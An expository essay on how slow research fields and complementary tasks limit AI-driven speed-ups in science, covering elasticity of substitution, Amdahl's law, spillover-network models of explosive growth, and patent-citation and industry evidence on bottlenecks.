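Suppose machines do half the tasks at a hundredth of the human cost, so g = 0.5 and C = 100. Suppose also that θ = −1, so r = 0.5. Then C^(−r) is 0.1, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and the speed-up is 1/0.55², or about 3.3. If the machines' work were free, the 0.05 would become zero and the speed-up would be 1/0.5² = 4. Making the machines' work free would therefore raise the speed-up by only about 0.7.

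Spending shifts toward the slow tasks, as in Baumol's economy. The slow half of the tasks takes 0.5/0.55, or about 91%, of the budget. Compared with a laboratory where people do everything, this one spends 1.8 times as much on the slow tasks and gets 1.8 times as much of them done. It spends less than a fifth as much on the fast tasks but gets 18 times as much of them done, so it does ten times as much fast work for each unit of slow work. A chemist might run ten times as many simulations before each experiment, for example, and so choose each experiment somewhat better.

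Suppose one half of the tasks becomes 10% more cost-effective. Research speeds up by about 0.9% if it is the fast half and by 9% if it is the slow half. Jones proves that the effect of a small gain in machines is proportional to the machines' share of spending, and the same algebra holds for people. This rule leaves out the cost of achieving the gain, so if making trials 10% cheaper is ten times as hard as making computation 10% cheaper, a research funder has no reason to prefer the trials.

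Widening the range of tasks that machines can do (raising g) has a much larger effect than making them better at the same tasks (raising C). With g at 0.5, raising C from 100 to 10,000 increases the speed-up only from 3.3 to 3.9. With C at 100, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 increases it from 3.3 to about 28.

Jones reaches the same conclusion when he starts from current spending, roughly a third of which goes on things other than labour. He uses the model to estimate what Amodei calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". With θ = −1, infinite productivity at everything machines now do would make progress 2.25 times as fast as today. If AI accounts for only half of that machine work and the rest is telescopes, buildings and the like, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people now do, however good it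 was at them. An infinitely capable AI that took over 90% of those tasks could in principle make progress 225 times as fast.

Modest increases in growth still matter over a long period. Jones calculates that after 150 years, living standards would be about 15 times today's if productivity grew by 1.8% a year, and some 50 times today's if it grew by 2.6%, which is about the 1.44-fold case.

### Amdahl's law

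If θ is very far below zero, no amount of one task makes up for a lack of another. Then r approaches 1, and the formula becomes 1/(g/C + 1 − g). With g = 0.5 and C = 100, the speed-up is 1.98. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can work on at the same time. If the other part is half the program, an unlimited number of processors can at most double its speed. The economy with a constant mix of goods had the same ceiling for the same reason.

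Jones connects Amdahl's law with θ = −1. Both give a speed-up of 1.98 if the laboratory keeps spending half its budget on each kind of task. The speed-up of 3.3 given above for θ = −1 is higher because the laboratory moves money from the fast tasks to the slow ones.

A laboratory can usually move money to where it is needed, but money can't shorten every step. A sponsor can pay for more trial sites to find patients sooner, but it can't shorten the 52 weeks of treatment. When steps must happen in sequence and each takes a fixed time, Amdahl's law is the better guide. Trials took up about three quarters of the Moderna project, so making everything else instant would have delivered the vaccine only about 1.3 times as fast.

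### Fields in place of tasks

The same formula can describe fields. Suppose a new medicine needs structural biology, chemistry and clinical research, and each field contributes a set of tasks. Clinical research is then the slow part, and C measures how much cheaper AI has made the other two fields' contributions.

Jones proposes something similar for the economy as a whole. Each research area has its own bottlenecks, and when the areas combine into overall progress, the slow ones again have the most influence. He calls this a "double bottleneck". Suppose AI is 100 times as cost-effective as people at half the tasks in half of all fields, and useless elsewhere. The fields where AI helps advance 3.3 times as fast, but combining them with the unchanged fields by the same formula, again with θ = −1, gives an overall speed-up of only about 1.7. Jones thinks health works similarly. People die of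 cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions, so extending life greatly would require progress against most of them.

This reading holds only if the outcome needs all of the fields and money can move into the slow field without driving up prices there. Jones takes wages and prices as given, which is reasonable for one laboratory but may be wrong for a whole field. If drug companies put everything they saved on chemistry into trials, they would compete for the same nurses and patients, and hospitals would charge more. In the example with half the work in each part and θ = −1, the ceiling is 4 because the slow part expands. If it could not expand, the ceiling would be 2.

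The formula also gives each field a single cost, but costs vary within a field. In biology, for example, an average of the costs of sequencing a genome and measuring a protein's structure would not accurately represent either.

A project also needs only some of a field's results. The chemists who wanted to block KRAS needed the structure of one protein with a compound in its hidden pocket. Doubling the output of structural biology would have helped them only if the extra structures had included that one. A field holds up a project when the result the project needs is missing, however fast or slow the field is overall. The weights in the formula should therefore come from the work a given project requires, rather than from the sizes of the fields or the number of papers they publish.

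Published results can also be reused for free, whereas in Jones's model a laboratory pays for each unit of every task. The formula therefore overstates how much supply dependencies slow progress, though it fits test dependencies better. It also ignores that a fast field can speed up a slow one, which requires a model with feedback between fields.

### When the ceiling disappears

All of these ceilings depend on θ being below zero, which is equivalent to an elasticity below 1. In the table, only the elasticity changes. Each part always has half the work, and the fast part always has a hundredfold cost advantage.

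| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up | Ceiling | Slow part's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 2.0 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 96% |
| 0.5 (θ = −1) | 3.3 | 4 | 91% |
| 1 | 10 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 50.5 | none | 1% |

At an elasticity of 1, the speed-up is C raised to the power g, here the square root of 100, or 10. The speed-up has no upper limit, but the slow part still holds research back, because the fast part has to become four times as cost-effective to double the overall speed. At an elasticity of 2, researchers spend nearly all their money on the fast part and largely give up the slow one.

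Baumol remarked in 1967 that the mass media had raised productivity spectacularly by creating close substitutes for live performance. A recording lets most listeners do without the concert, even though the quintet plays no faster. Similarly, AlphaFold can often replace measuring a single protein's shape, but not observing how it moves. The elasticity of substitution between two fields therefore depends on the research question, and the same two fields can be substitutes in one project and complements in another.

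When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the ceiling on overall progress rises only as fast as the slow part improves, as in the imaginary project whose trials became 3% faster every year. When the elasticity is 1 or higher, the slow part does not cap the growth rate.

### Weak links in the wider economy

A 2019 study by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that bottlenecks may constrain the effect of automation on growth, according to the summary by Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Explosive growth, meaning growth that keeps accelerating, remained possible if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, so the argument depends on whether any essential work is left unautomated.

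Charles Jones (a different economist from Benjamin Jones) and Christopher Tonetti tried to quantify this. They call tasks weak links when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, because total output then stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. In their model, a firm hands a task to machines when machines become cheaper than people. The switch brings almost no gain, since the two cost the same at that point. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at each task at least three percentage points a year faster than people have.

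Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. They found that 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred. This agrees with Benjamin Jones's result that the range of tasks matters more than doing a few of them very well. The 87% figure is uncertain, however, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year. They describe this step as heroic and warn that the numbers may change.

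For the future, they simulate two cases. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Both cases assume a pace of automation seen in the past, so the explosion would come sooner if AI took over tasks faster than computers ever did. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large gains will be delayed because growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of these tasks.

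However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites models by Davidson and others in which fields feed into one another and explosive growth can happen despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

### How well economists know the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. They base this on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, many of which estimate values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because firms that replace workers with machines are partly reassigning tasks. They also note that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although businesses now use vastly more computing. We would expect this if computing and other inputs were complements. But this evidence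 comes from ordinary businesses, and research may differ.

For research itself, Benjamin Jones relies mainly on a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. The estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they show how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. They don't show how far a simulation makes up for a missing experiment, where θ could be higher or lower.

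Jones notes that inverting by hand one of the large matrices economists use in their statistics would take him his whole life, while his computer does it in a minute. Yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times faster. This is good evidence that calculation and the rest of economics are complements, but it is not enough to determine the elasticity of substitution between them. Even with an elasticity slightly above 1, progress could have been unremarkable if matrix inversion was a small enough part of the work.

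The most direct attempt to measure the elasticity in research is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which covers AI research. It uses figures on wages, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, that increase implies an elasticity of about 2.6, which would make computing and researchers substitutes.

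But the companies' models were also growing, and a test on a small model may not show how a large one will behave. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The second estimate of the elasticity is −0.1, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero, the value for perfect complements.

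Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which estimate is right. The first uses better data, but if its method were sound, accounting for the size of the models should not have changed the result. The second depends heavily on a guess about how much computing companies use for experiments, which they rarely reveal. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. The whole analysis has only 27 observations. One estimate would put AI research beyond the bottom row of the table above, and the other would put it at the very top.

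With so little evidence, most authors assume a value for the elasticity of substitution. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes research tasks are complements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies thinking by physical work, with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, which implies an elasticity of exactly 1. It takes the 0.7 from American data showing that about 70% of research spending goes on labour.

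If thinking had a 70% share and became a thousand times more abundant while physical work stayed the same, research effort would rise about 126-fold under the multiplicative formula, but only 3.3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. Spending data from a single year can't show which is right, because the same shares are compatible with any elasticity. Economists would have to observe how the shares change as one input becomes cheaper, or run experiments. Jones suggests giving teams different amounts of each input for the same research problem and measuring how much they achieve.

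## How a slow field affects the others in a network of fields

Work on sotorasib moved mostly in one direction, from the discovery of a mutation to trials in patients. Many fields also help the fields they depend on. Structural biologists provided the data behind AlphaFold, and AlphaFold's predictions now help them interpret microscope images. In a network like this, a slow field holds the others back, but their progress also speeds it up. The net effect depends on how strong the links are and on whether more from one field can make up for too little from another.

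### Two fields, one fast and one slow

Suppose a fast field, such as computational chemistry, depends on its own research input, R, and on the output, S, of a slow field, such as laboratory measurement. AI makes R grow by 50% a year, while S grows by 3% a year. Both rates compound continuously, so multiplying two quantities adds their growth rates.

Let A be the level of knowledge in the fast field, and suppose that returns to research diminish with an exponent of 1. A field that has doubled its knowledge then needs twice as much effort to keep growing at the same rate. If the two inputs multiply each other, each with an exponent of 1, then

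growth rate of A = k × R × S / A,

where k is a constant. Growth can be steady only if A rises exactly as fast as R × S. If A rises more slowly, the fraction gets larger and growth picks up. If A rises faster, growth falls back. In the long run the fast field therefore grows by 50% + 3%, or 53% a year.

Now suppose the inputs are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so 2/(1/R + 1/S) replaces R × S in the formula. After some years R is so large that 1/R is negligible, and the combined input is about 2 × S, which grows by only 3% a year. As a result, the fast field's growth eventually falls to 3% too.

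In the table, R and S both start at 1, and the fast field initially grows by 3% a year. The level is the fast field's knowledge relative to that of a field that kept growing at 3%.

| Year | Growth if inputs multiply | Level | Growth if inputs are complements | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 1.5 | 5.1% | 1.07 |
| 10 | 49% | 9.1 | 5.0% | 1.19 |
| 20 | 53% | 1,250 | 4.3% | 1.40 |
| 50 | 53% | 4 billion | 3.4% | 1.76 |

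When the inputs are complements, the fast field still gains. Its growth peaks at about 5.2% in the sixth or seventh year and takes decades to fall back, and the field ends up with twice the knowledge it would otherwise have had. The gain is capped at a factor of 2, as in Amdahl's law, because nobody in this example can move money from the fast input to the slow one. Someone who measured growth in year ten would find the field advancing nearly 70% faster than before and might not notice that the faster growth was temporary.

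The figure of 4 billion illustrates the problem with assuming that inputs multiply. Under that assumption, enough computation can make up for any shortage of measurement, which few chemists would believe over such a wide range. Multiplication may still fairly describe a few years of moderate change.

### When the fast field helps the slow one

So far the slow field has gained nothing from its neighbour. Suppose now that each 1% of progress in the fast field makes research in the slow field s% more productive, on top of the slow field's own 3% a year. If s is 0.2, for example, a doubling of knowledge in computational chemistry makes measurement about 15% more productive. The long-run growth rates become:

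| Strength of the help (s) | Inputs multiply: fast field | Inputs multiply: slow field | Complements: both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 16% | 3.75% |
| 0.5 | 106% | 56% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 530% | 480% | 30% |

When the inputs are complements, the fast field's help speeds up the slow field much less, because the slow field benefits only from what the fast field discovers, and the fast field has itself slowed down. Both fields then grow at 3%/(1 − s), so a moderately strong link (s = 0.5) still doubles the growth rate, from 3% to 6%. A fast field can therefore raise the cap on its own growth by improving the slow field's methods.

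The strength of the help, s, probably varies a great deal within a field. AlphaFold's predictions made it much easier to model the nuclear pore from blurred images, so s may be fairly high for that kind of work, but they don't shorten a year of treatment in a clinical trial.

The general rule for two fields is a short piece of algebra. Let d₁ and d₂ be the exponents of diminishing returns in the two fields, r₁ and r₂ the growth of their own research effort, s₁₂ the spillover into field 1 from field 2, and s₂₁ the spillover into field 2 from field 1. If the inputs multiply, steady growth requires that

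d₁ × growth₁ = r₁ + s₁₂ × growth₂, and
d₂ × growth₂ = r₂ + s₂₁ × growth₁.

Solving these gives

growth₁ = (d₂ × r₁ + s₁₂ × r₂) / (d₁ × d₂ − s₁₂ × s₂₁).

As the product of the spillovers approaches the product of the diminishing-returns exponents, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the growth rate rises without limit. Once the spillover product is larger, no steady rate exists and growth becomes explosive. Two fields can grow explosively together even if each field alone would slow down unless its effort kept growing. For example, exponents of 1 and 3 multiply to 3, while spillovers of 2 and 1.6 multiply to 3.2.

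### The model of Davidson and colleagues

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to any number of research sectors. They also add an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research.

They collect the links in an interaction matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every sector. Each entry gives the percentage by which new discoveries in the row's sector increase when the column's sector has 1% more knowledge. For the two fields above, the rows are (1 − d₁, s₁₂) and (s₂₁, 1 − d₂). Growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops. With two fields, checking whether it exceeds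 1 is the same as comparing the two products.

Davidson and colleagues divide research into three fields and set the exponent of diminishing returns at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. With these values, each time a field's technology doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes twice as much research effort in software, about 15% more in hardware and almost nine times as much in general research.

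They calculate from these numbers that growth becomes explosive once AI takes over 20% of tasks if automation is limited to hardware research, 17% if it covers hardware and software research, and 13% if it extends across all research and ordinary production.

A simplified calculation gives the same figures. Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks and that the tasks multiply each other, so that 1% more AI work yields f% more research effort. AI work depends on the quality of both chips and software. If chips improve by 1%, hardware research effort rises by f%, which supports a further improvement of 5f% after dividing by hardware's exponent of 0.2. The loop sustains itself if 5f is greater than 1, so f must be above 20%. Software's exponent is 1, so it adds f, which raises the total to 6f and lowers the threshold to 17%. If capital earns a third of income, general research and the automated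 production of goods add about 1.5f more by increasing the output that pays for chips. This brings the total to about 7.5f and the threshold to 13%.

Software research alone is exactly on the boundary, because f/1 reaches 1 only at full automation. A little automation elsewhere is enough to cross it. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy can do that, so the result shows only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

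These thresholds depend heavily on the hardware exponent. If it is 0.5 instead of 0.2, AI would have to automate a third of hardware and software research rather than 17%. The 0.2 value reflects decades in which chips improved extraordinarily fast. Chip designers still depend on fabrication plants to test their work, and if building and running those plants becomes the bottleneck, past data on chip research will make the loop look stronger than it is.

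### How fast automation has to advance

The thresholds treat tasks as if a surplus of one could make up for a shortage of another. Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

The required speed follows from the arithmetic of complementary tasks, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* works out for AI research. Let h be the share of tasks that only people can do, and e the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1. However much work the machines do, total research effort can't exceed

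(1/h)^(1/(1 − e))

times what the people could achieve alone. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling of 4 that applies when people are needed for half the tasks rises to 16 when they are needed for a quarter, and to 100 when they are needed for a tenth.

For bottlenecks not to matter, this ceiling has to rise at least as fast as the amount of machine work. The share of tasks that only people can do must therefore shrink at least (1 − e) times as fast as machine work grows. If machine work doubles every year and the elasticity is 0.5, the human share has to fall by 29% a year. A share that started at half of all tasks would be a quarter after two years and less than 2% after ten. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti assume, the share would have to fall by 38% a year. If the tasks were perfect complements, it would have to halve every year.

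If automation advances more slowly than this, its pace determines how fast research grows. For example, if the human share falls by 10% a year and the elasticity is 0.5, research effort can grow by at most about 23% a year in the long run, no matter how quickly machines multiply. If the share stops falling, automation stops adding to growth and the ceiling becomes permanent.

Explosive growth requires more, because automation must also outpace the rising difficulty of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* breaks this into two conditions. Each doubling of total past research effort must more than double the supply of AI research labour, and it must also more than double the ceiling set by human-only tasks. Exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other, because extra AI workers can't do the human-only tasks, and automating more tasks without adding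 AI workers only spreads the existing ones more thinly.

Using recent trends, the paper estimates that each doubling of effort yields 3.45 doublings of the ceiling (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 doublings of AI labour (range 0.45 to 2.52). These ranges are wide, and both conditions held in 49% of simulations, so it is unclear whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration. In 80% of them, the weaker condition was the supply of AI labour, meaning the number of AI workers rather than the range of their skills.

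That result applies only to replacing human thinking. The model leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new systems. This omission is serious for a comparison with laboratory science, because experimental computing is the closest thing AI research has to a slow laboratory.

### Biology, chemistry and medicine as one sector

Davidson and colleagues ask whether automating AI research could start an explosion, and three sectors may be enough to answer that. In the simplified calculation above, general research supplies only about a fifteenth of the combined strength of the loops. Biology, chemistry and medicine are all part of general research, so slow clinical trials barely change the answer. But because the model groups these fields together, it can't show how much a lag in clinical research would hold back chemistry, or how much progress in chemistry would help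 clinical research.

Treating several fields as one sector can also give a misleading growth rate. Suppose general research consisted of two fields, with exponents of 1 and 5, and research effort in each grew by 6% a year. The first field would advance by 6% a year and the second by 1.2%. A single sector with the average exponent, 3, would advance by 2%. The true growth rate of an outcome that draws on both fields depends on how they combine. If they are complements, it falls towards 1.2% in the long run. If they multiply with equal weights, it is 3.6%, and if they are close substitutes, it rises towards 6%. Using one exponent for all of science could therefore overstate or understate progress.

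Another difficulty is that spillover models track accumulated knowledge, which any number of researchers can reuse. They suit supply dependencies that consist of data or methods. They suit instruments less well, because only one team can use a microscope at a time, although its design spreads as freely as other knowledge.

Test dependencies fit this model badly, because progress depends on the number of trials that hospitals can run this year, and past results only help them choose. Suppose that promising drug candidates increase by 50% a year and trial places by 3%. The queue of untested drugs will grow, while the number tested will rise by only 3% a year. Companies can use the surplus to test only the best candidates. If 8% of the drugs entering trials now win approval, perfect selection would multiply approvals by 12.5. After that, approvals could grow only as fast as trials. As in the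 complements example, the field gains in level and then slows to the pace of the scarce input.

A more useful model of science would give each field its own exponent. It would represent supply dependencies as spillovers and testing dependencies as a capacity that each result uses up. Economists would also need estimates of how strongly each field helps the others.

### The innovation network of Liu and Ma

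Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, use a much more detailed network to study how a country should divide its scientists among sectors when discoveries in one sector help researchers in others.

In the model, a sector's researchers are more productive when there is more knowledge in the sectors they draw on. The sectors' contributions are multiplied together, with exponents that add up to 1. This assumption rules out explosive growth. It also keeps growth from fading, because when knowledge grows by the same proportion in every sector, researchers' productivity rises just enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding something new.

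In the long run every sector's knowledge grows at the same rate. Each sector influences that common rate in proportion to its innovation centrality, a score that is high when other high-scoring sectors rely on the sector's knowledge. A slow sector therefore slows the others, and the effect is larger when its centrality is higher.

In a network of two fields, suppose the fast field draws 80% on its own knowledge and 20% on the slow field's, while the slow field draws equally on both. The centralities are then about 0.71 and 0.29. If AI makes researchers in the fast field ten times as productive, long-run growth rises by the same amount in both fields, even though the slow field's researchers are no more productive. The increase is 71% of what the fast field would have gained if it had relied only on its own knowledge. If the two fields started out level, the fast field ends up about 27 times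 ahead, and the gap then stays constant.

This outcome is milder than in the complements example because the model assumes that contributions multiply. Liu and Ma also consider a version in which the strength of the links changes as knowledge accumulates, and they show that their formula for the benefits of moving scientists between sectors still holds approximately for small changes around steady growth. But a hundredfold speed-up in one field is a large change, and it could push the network into a range where a scarce input matters far more.

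Liu and Ma measure the network using citations among more than 36 million patents granted or filed in over 40 jurisdictions between 1976 and 2020, sorted into 131 technology classes. Medical science, computing and semiconductors are among the most central. Because citations could reflect two industries booming at the same time, Liu and Ma also use tax changes that made research cheaper in some sectors than in others. When these changes increased research in a sector, innovation later rose in the sectors that build on its knowledge, but not in the sectors whose knowledge it uses. This is good evidence that knowledge flows in the direction the citations suggest.

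The patent data can't establish whether slow clinical trials hold back the whole network, even though medical science is central to it. Companies usually patent a compound before they test it in people, so later inventors can cite the patent whether or not the trials finish. The data therefore capture medicine's role as a source of ideas much better than its role in testing ideas from other fields. Liu and Ma note that the same method could map scientific fields. In a 2025 presentation with the same title, Chen, Liu and Ma show a version of the network with science added.

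Weak domestic research in a field such as semiconductors also matters less when a country can learn from foreign patents. About 70% of the citations in American patents are to other American patents, but the domestic share is well below half in China, South Korea and Germany. Liu and Ma conclude that countries which learn mostly from abroad have less reason to concentrate on the central sectors, because they receive much of that knowledge anyway.

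Liu and Ma estimate that the best division of American research across sectors would be worth as much as a permanent 8% rise in consumption. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated a gain of more than 19.6% merely from dividing research as efficiently as Japan does. They revised the paper considerably between the two versions, and such a large change is a reason to treat the size of the gain with caution. The finding that central sectors deserve more research than their direct value to consumers would justify does not depend on the exact figure.

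### Whether the loops are strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a feedback loop in a network of fields by multiplying the elasticities of its links. Each elasticity is the percentage by which one step responds to a 1% change in the step before it. If three links have elasticities of 2, 2 and 0.1, the loop's strength is 0.4. A very slow field can therefore disable a loop whose other links are strong. The strengths of separate loops add up, however, so knowledge that reaches a field by a different route can keep the total above 1.

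They apply this to AI research, where better AI systems help design still better ones. Recent data suggest that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort put into improving them have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in total research effort has produced about 1% more efficiency. A 1% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

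The current figure appears to be below the 15% threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach 15% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold estimate is probably too high.

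The calculation is rough, and they expect the true value to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is evidence that AI has become much more useful in research, but if research effort has grown faster while efficiency has grown at the same rate, each unit of effort now yields less.

An accelerating loop can also stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose efficiency depends on two components, only one of which AI can improve. If the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency A follows

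1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

This has the same form as the complements example. While both components are equally efficient, a 1% improvement in the second raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the second is ten times as efficient, another 1% improvement raises it by only about 0.09%. If the rest of the loop has a strength of 3, the strength of the whole loop starts at 1.5, which is enough for growth to accelerate, and falls to about 0.27. Growth would accelerate for a while and then fade, unless AI also began to improve the first component. Data that ended during the acceleration would look like the start of an explosion.

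This can happen even if the components don't depend on one another. Some algorithms are already close to their physical limits, and one that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate on narrow tasks with quick, cheap tests, such as software and mathematics, than across the board. They suggest that breakthroughs in computational chemistry might lead to new materials while messier fields remain slow. Experience with GNoME's crystals makes the materials part of that suggestion doubtful. In terms of their formula, AI has improved the prediction component but not the synthesis component.

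They leave models with several research sectors to future work. Such a model would need an elasticity for each link between fields, including the links between computers and laboratories in both directions.

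## What citations, industry statistics and surveys show

To know how much a slow field holds back the others, economists would need to know how much each field relies on every other and how easily it could do without them. Citations give the broadest evidence of which fields rely on which, because scientists and inventors have made millions of them.

### Who builds on whom

In 2016 Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr published a map of how technologies build on one another, based on 1.8 million American patents and the earlier patents they cite. Each patent belongs to a technology class, such as semiconductors or organic chemistry. If patents in one class often cite patents in another, the cited class is "upstream", meaning it supplies ideas to the citing class.

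They then tested whether the map could predict later invention. They measured the links between patent classes from citations made between 1975 and 1994, then calculated how much patenting had grown in each class's upstream classes, giving more weight to the classes it cited most. Classes whose upstream patenting had grown more produced more patents after 1995. Later inventions can't have shaped the map, but a boom in demand that began before 1995 could still have raised patenting in several linked classes at once.

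This method can show that invention tends to be slower in fields whose suppliers of ideas are slow, but it can't detect a bottleneck. For example, 60% of the citations medical devices give to other classes might go to electronics and 40% to materials. If patenting grows by 10% in electronics and not at all in materials, the weighted average is 6%, the same as if it grew by 6% in both. Treating these cases as equal assumes that faster growth in electronics makes up for slower growth in materials. If the two fields were complements, device makers would do worse in the first case.

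A year later Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations among 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research papers, counting the fewest steps between patents and papers. If a patent cites a paper, that paper is one step away. If that paper cites an older one that no patent cites directly, the older one is two steps away. They found that 80% of papers cited at least once led to a patent through such a chain, and 61% of patents led back to a paper. Most of the linked papers and patents were two to four steps from the other side.

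The citation distance between papers and patents varies widely by field. Nanotechnology papers tend to be close to patents, while mathematics papers are among the farthest. Satellite navigation is an example of a long route from mathematics to technology. GPS receivers give correct positions only because engineers allow for the effects of relativity on the satellites' clocks. Einstein wrote the general theory of relativity in a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s. Satellite navigation also needed rockets and atomic clocks, so neither Riemann nor Einstein could have built it.

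Mathematics is one of the fields that AI is speeding up most, so its distance from patents matters. If most new theorems reach inventions through physics, engineering or some other field, proving them faster shortens only the first stage of the route. However, Ahmadpoor and Jones measured this distance in citation steps, not years, and some steps take little time. For example, a programmer can turn a new algorithm into working software within weeks. They also used the shortest citation chain, so a single unimportant citation can make a paper look close to a technology that hardly used it.

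Every map of citations has this problem, because a citation shows at most that a work was used, not that it was needed. Patent examiners cite documents that the inventors may never have read, and scientists cite some papers only to place their own work in context.

Some of the strongest dependencies leave few citations. A chemist who identifies a compound by NMR seldom cites the physicists who discovered the effect, and a biologist who uses a synchrotron rarely cites the people who designed its magnets. Citations also come only from finished work, so they are scarcest where a dependency has done the most harm. If a company abandons a drug because it can't find enough patients for a trial, nobody writes the paper that would have cited the earlier research.

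To show that an input was indispensable, researchers need cases where it became scarcer or cheaper for reasons unrelated to the work that uses it. The tax changes that Liu and Ma studied are such a case, but even from these, researchers can't tell whether extra research in another sector would have worked just as well.

### Uneven progress among suppliers

Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023), in *Bottlenecks*, tested for this kind of shortage in American industry. They wanted to explain why total factor productivity (TFP), their measure of productivity, has grown slowly in most decades since the 1970s even though patenting has increased. The number of patents granted each year in the United States rose from 99,000 in 1990 to 208,000 in 2010, and computing and electronics accounted for about 87,000 of the 109,000 increase.

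The proposed explanation is that a new product usually needs several inputs to improve together. On this account, batteries became a bottleneck for car makers because engine software and sensors improved faster. When Toyota introduced the Prius in 1997, its nickel battery could only assist a petrol engine. Mass production of fully electric cars had to wait for lithium-ion batteries, which chemists had invented in 1973 and refined during the 1980s.

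Industry statistics can show whether inputs are complements or substitutes. Suppose an industry depends equally on two inputs. If both double, its output doubles, whatever the elasticity of substitution. If one quadruples and the other stays the same, the inputs' average growth rate is the same, but output rises 1.6-fold with an elasticity of 0.5, doubles with an elasticity of 1, and rises 2.25-fold with an elasticity of 2. So if industries whose suppliers improve unevenly grow more slowly than industries whose suppliers improve together at the same average rate, the inputs are behaving like complements, and if they grow faster, like substitutes.

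Acemoglu and his co-authors used data on 462 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007, including what each one buys from the others. For every industry, they calculated the average TFP growth of its suppliers and the variance, which measures how widely the suppliers differ. They estimated that, with the same average, doubling the variance was associated with TFP growth about 0.9 percentage points slower in the industry itself. For example, if half of an industry's suppliers improve by 4% a year and half not at all, doubling the variance means changing those rates to about 4.8% and −0.8%.

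The variance in progress among suppliers rose over the three decades. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) estimate in *Bottlenecks* that if it had stayed at its 1977 to 1987 level, US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 as it did. The 2023 draft reported the same doubling but put the hypothetical growth rate above the actual rates of the two earlier decades, while the 2024 version describes it only as close to them. In the later version, uneven progress therefore roughly accounts for the slowdown but does not hide an acceleration.

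They also estimated the effect of more balanced productivity growth. If TFP growth had been a fifth slower in the ten fastest industries, and enough faster in the slower half of industries to keep the suppliers' average the same, manufacturing TFP would have grown 1.1 percentage points faster. The industries they identify as leading bottlenecks include pharmaceutical preparations, basic inorganic chemicals and electronic connectors. Surgical and medical instruments is among the industries most held back. The pharmaceutical figures describe productivity in industries that make drugs, not how quickly researchers find new ones, so they are not evidence about the effect of slow clinical trials.

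A recession or a new technology, for example, may have affected suppliers and their customers at the same time. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by using technological progress outside the United States to predict how uneven the American suppliers would be, and obtained very similar results. They also found that an industry's growth was related to how uneven its suppliers were at the time, not to how uneven they became later.

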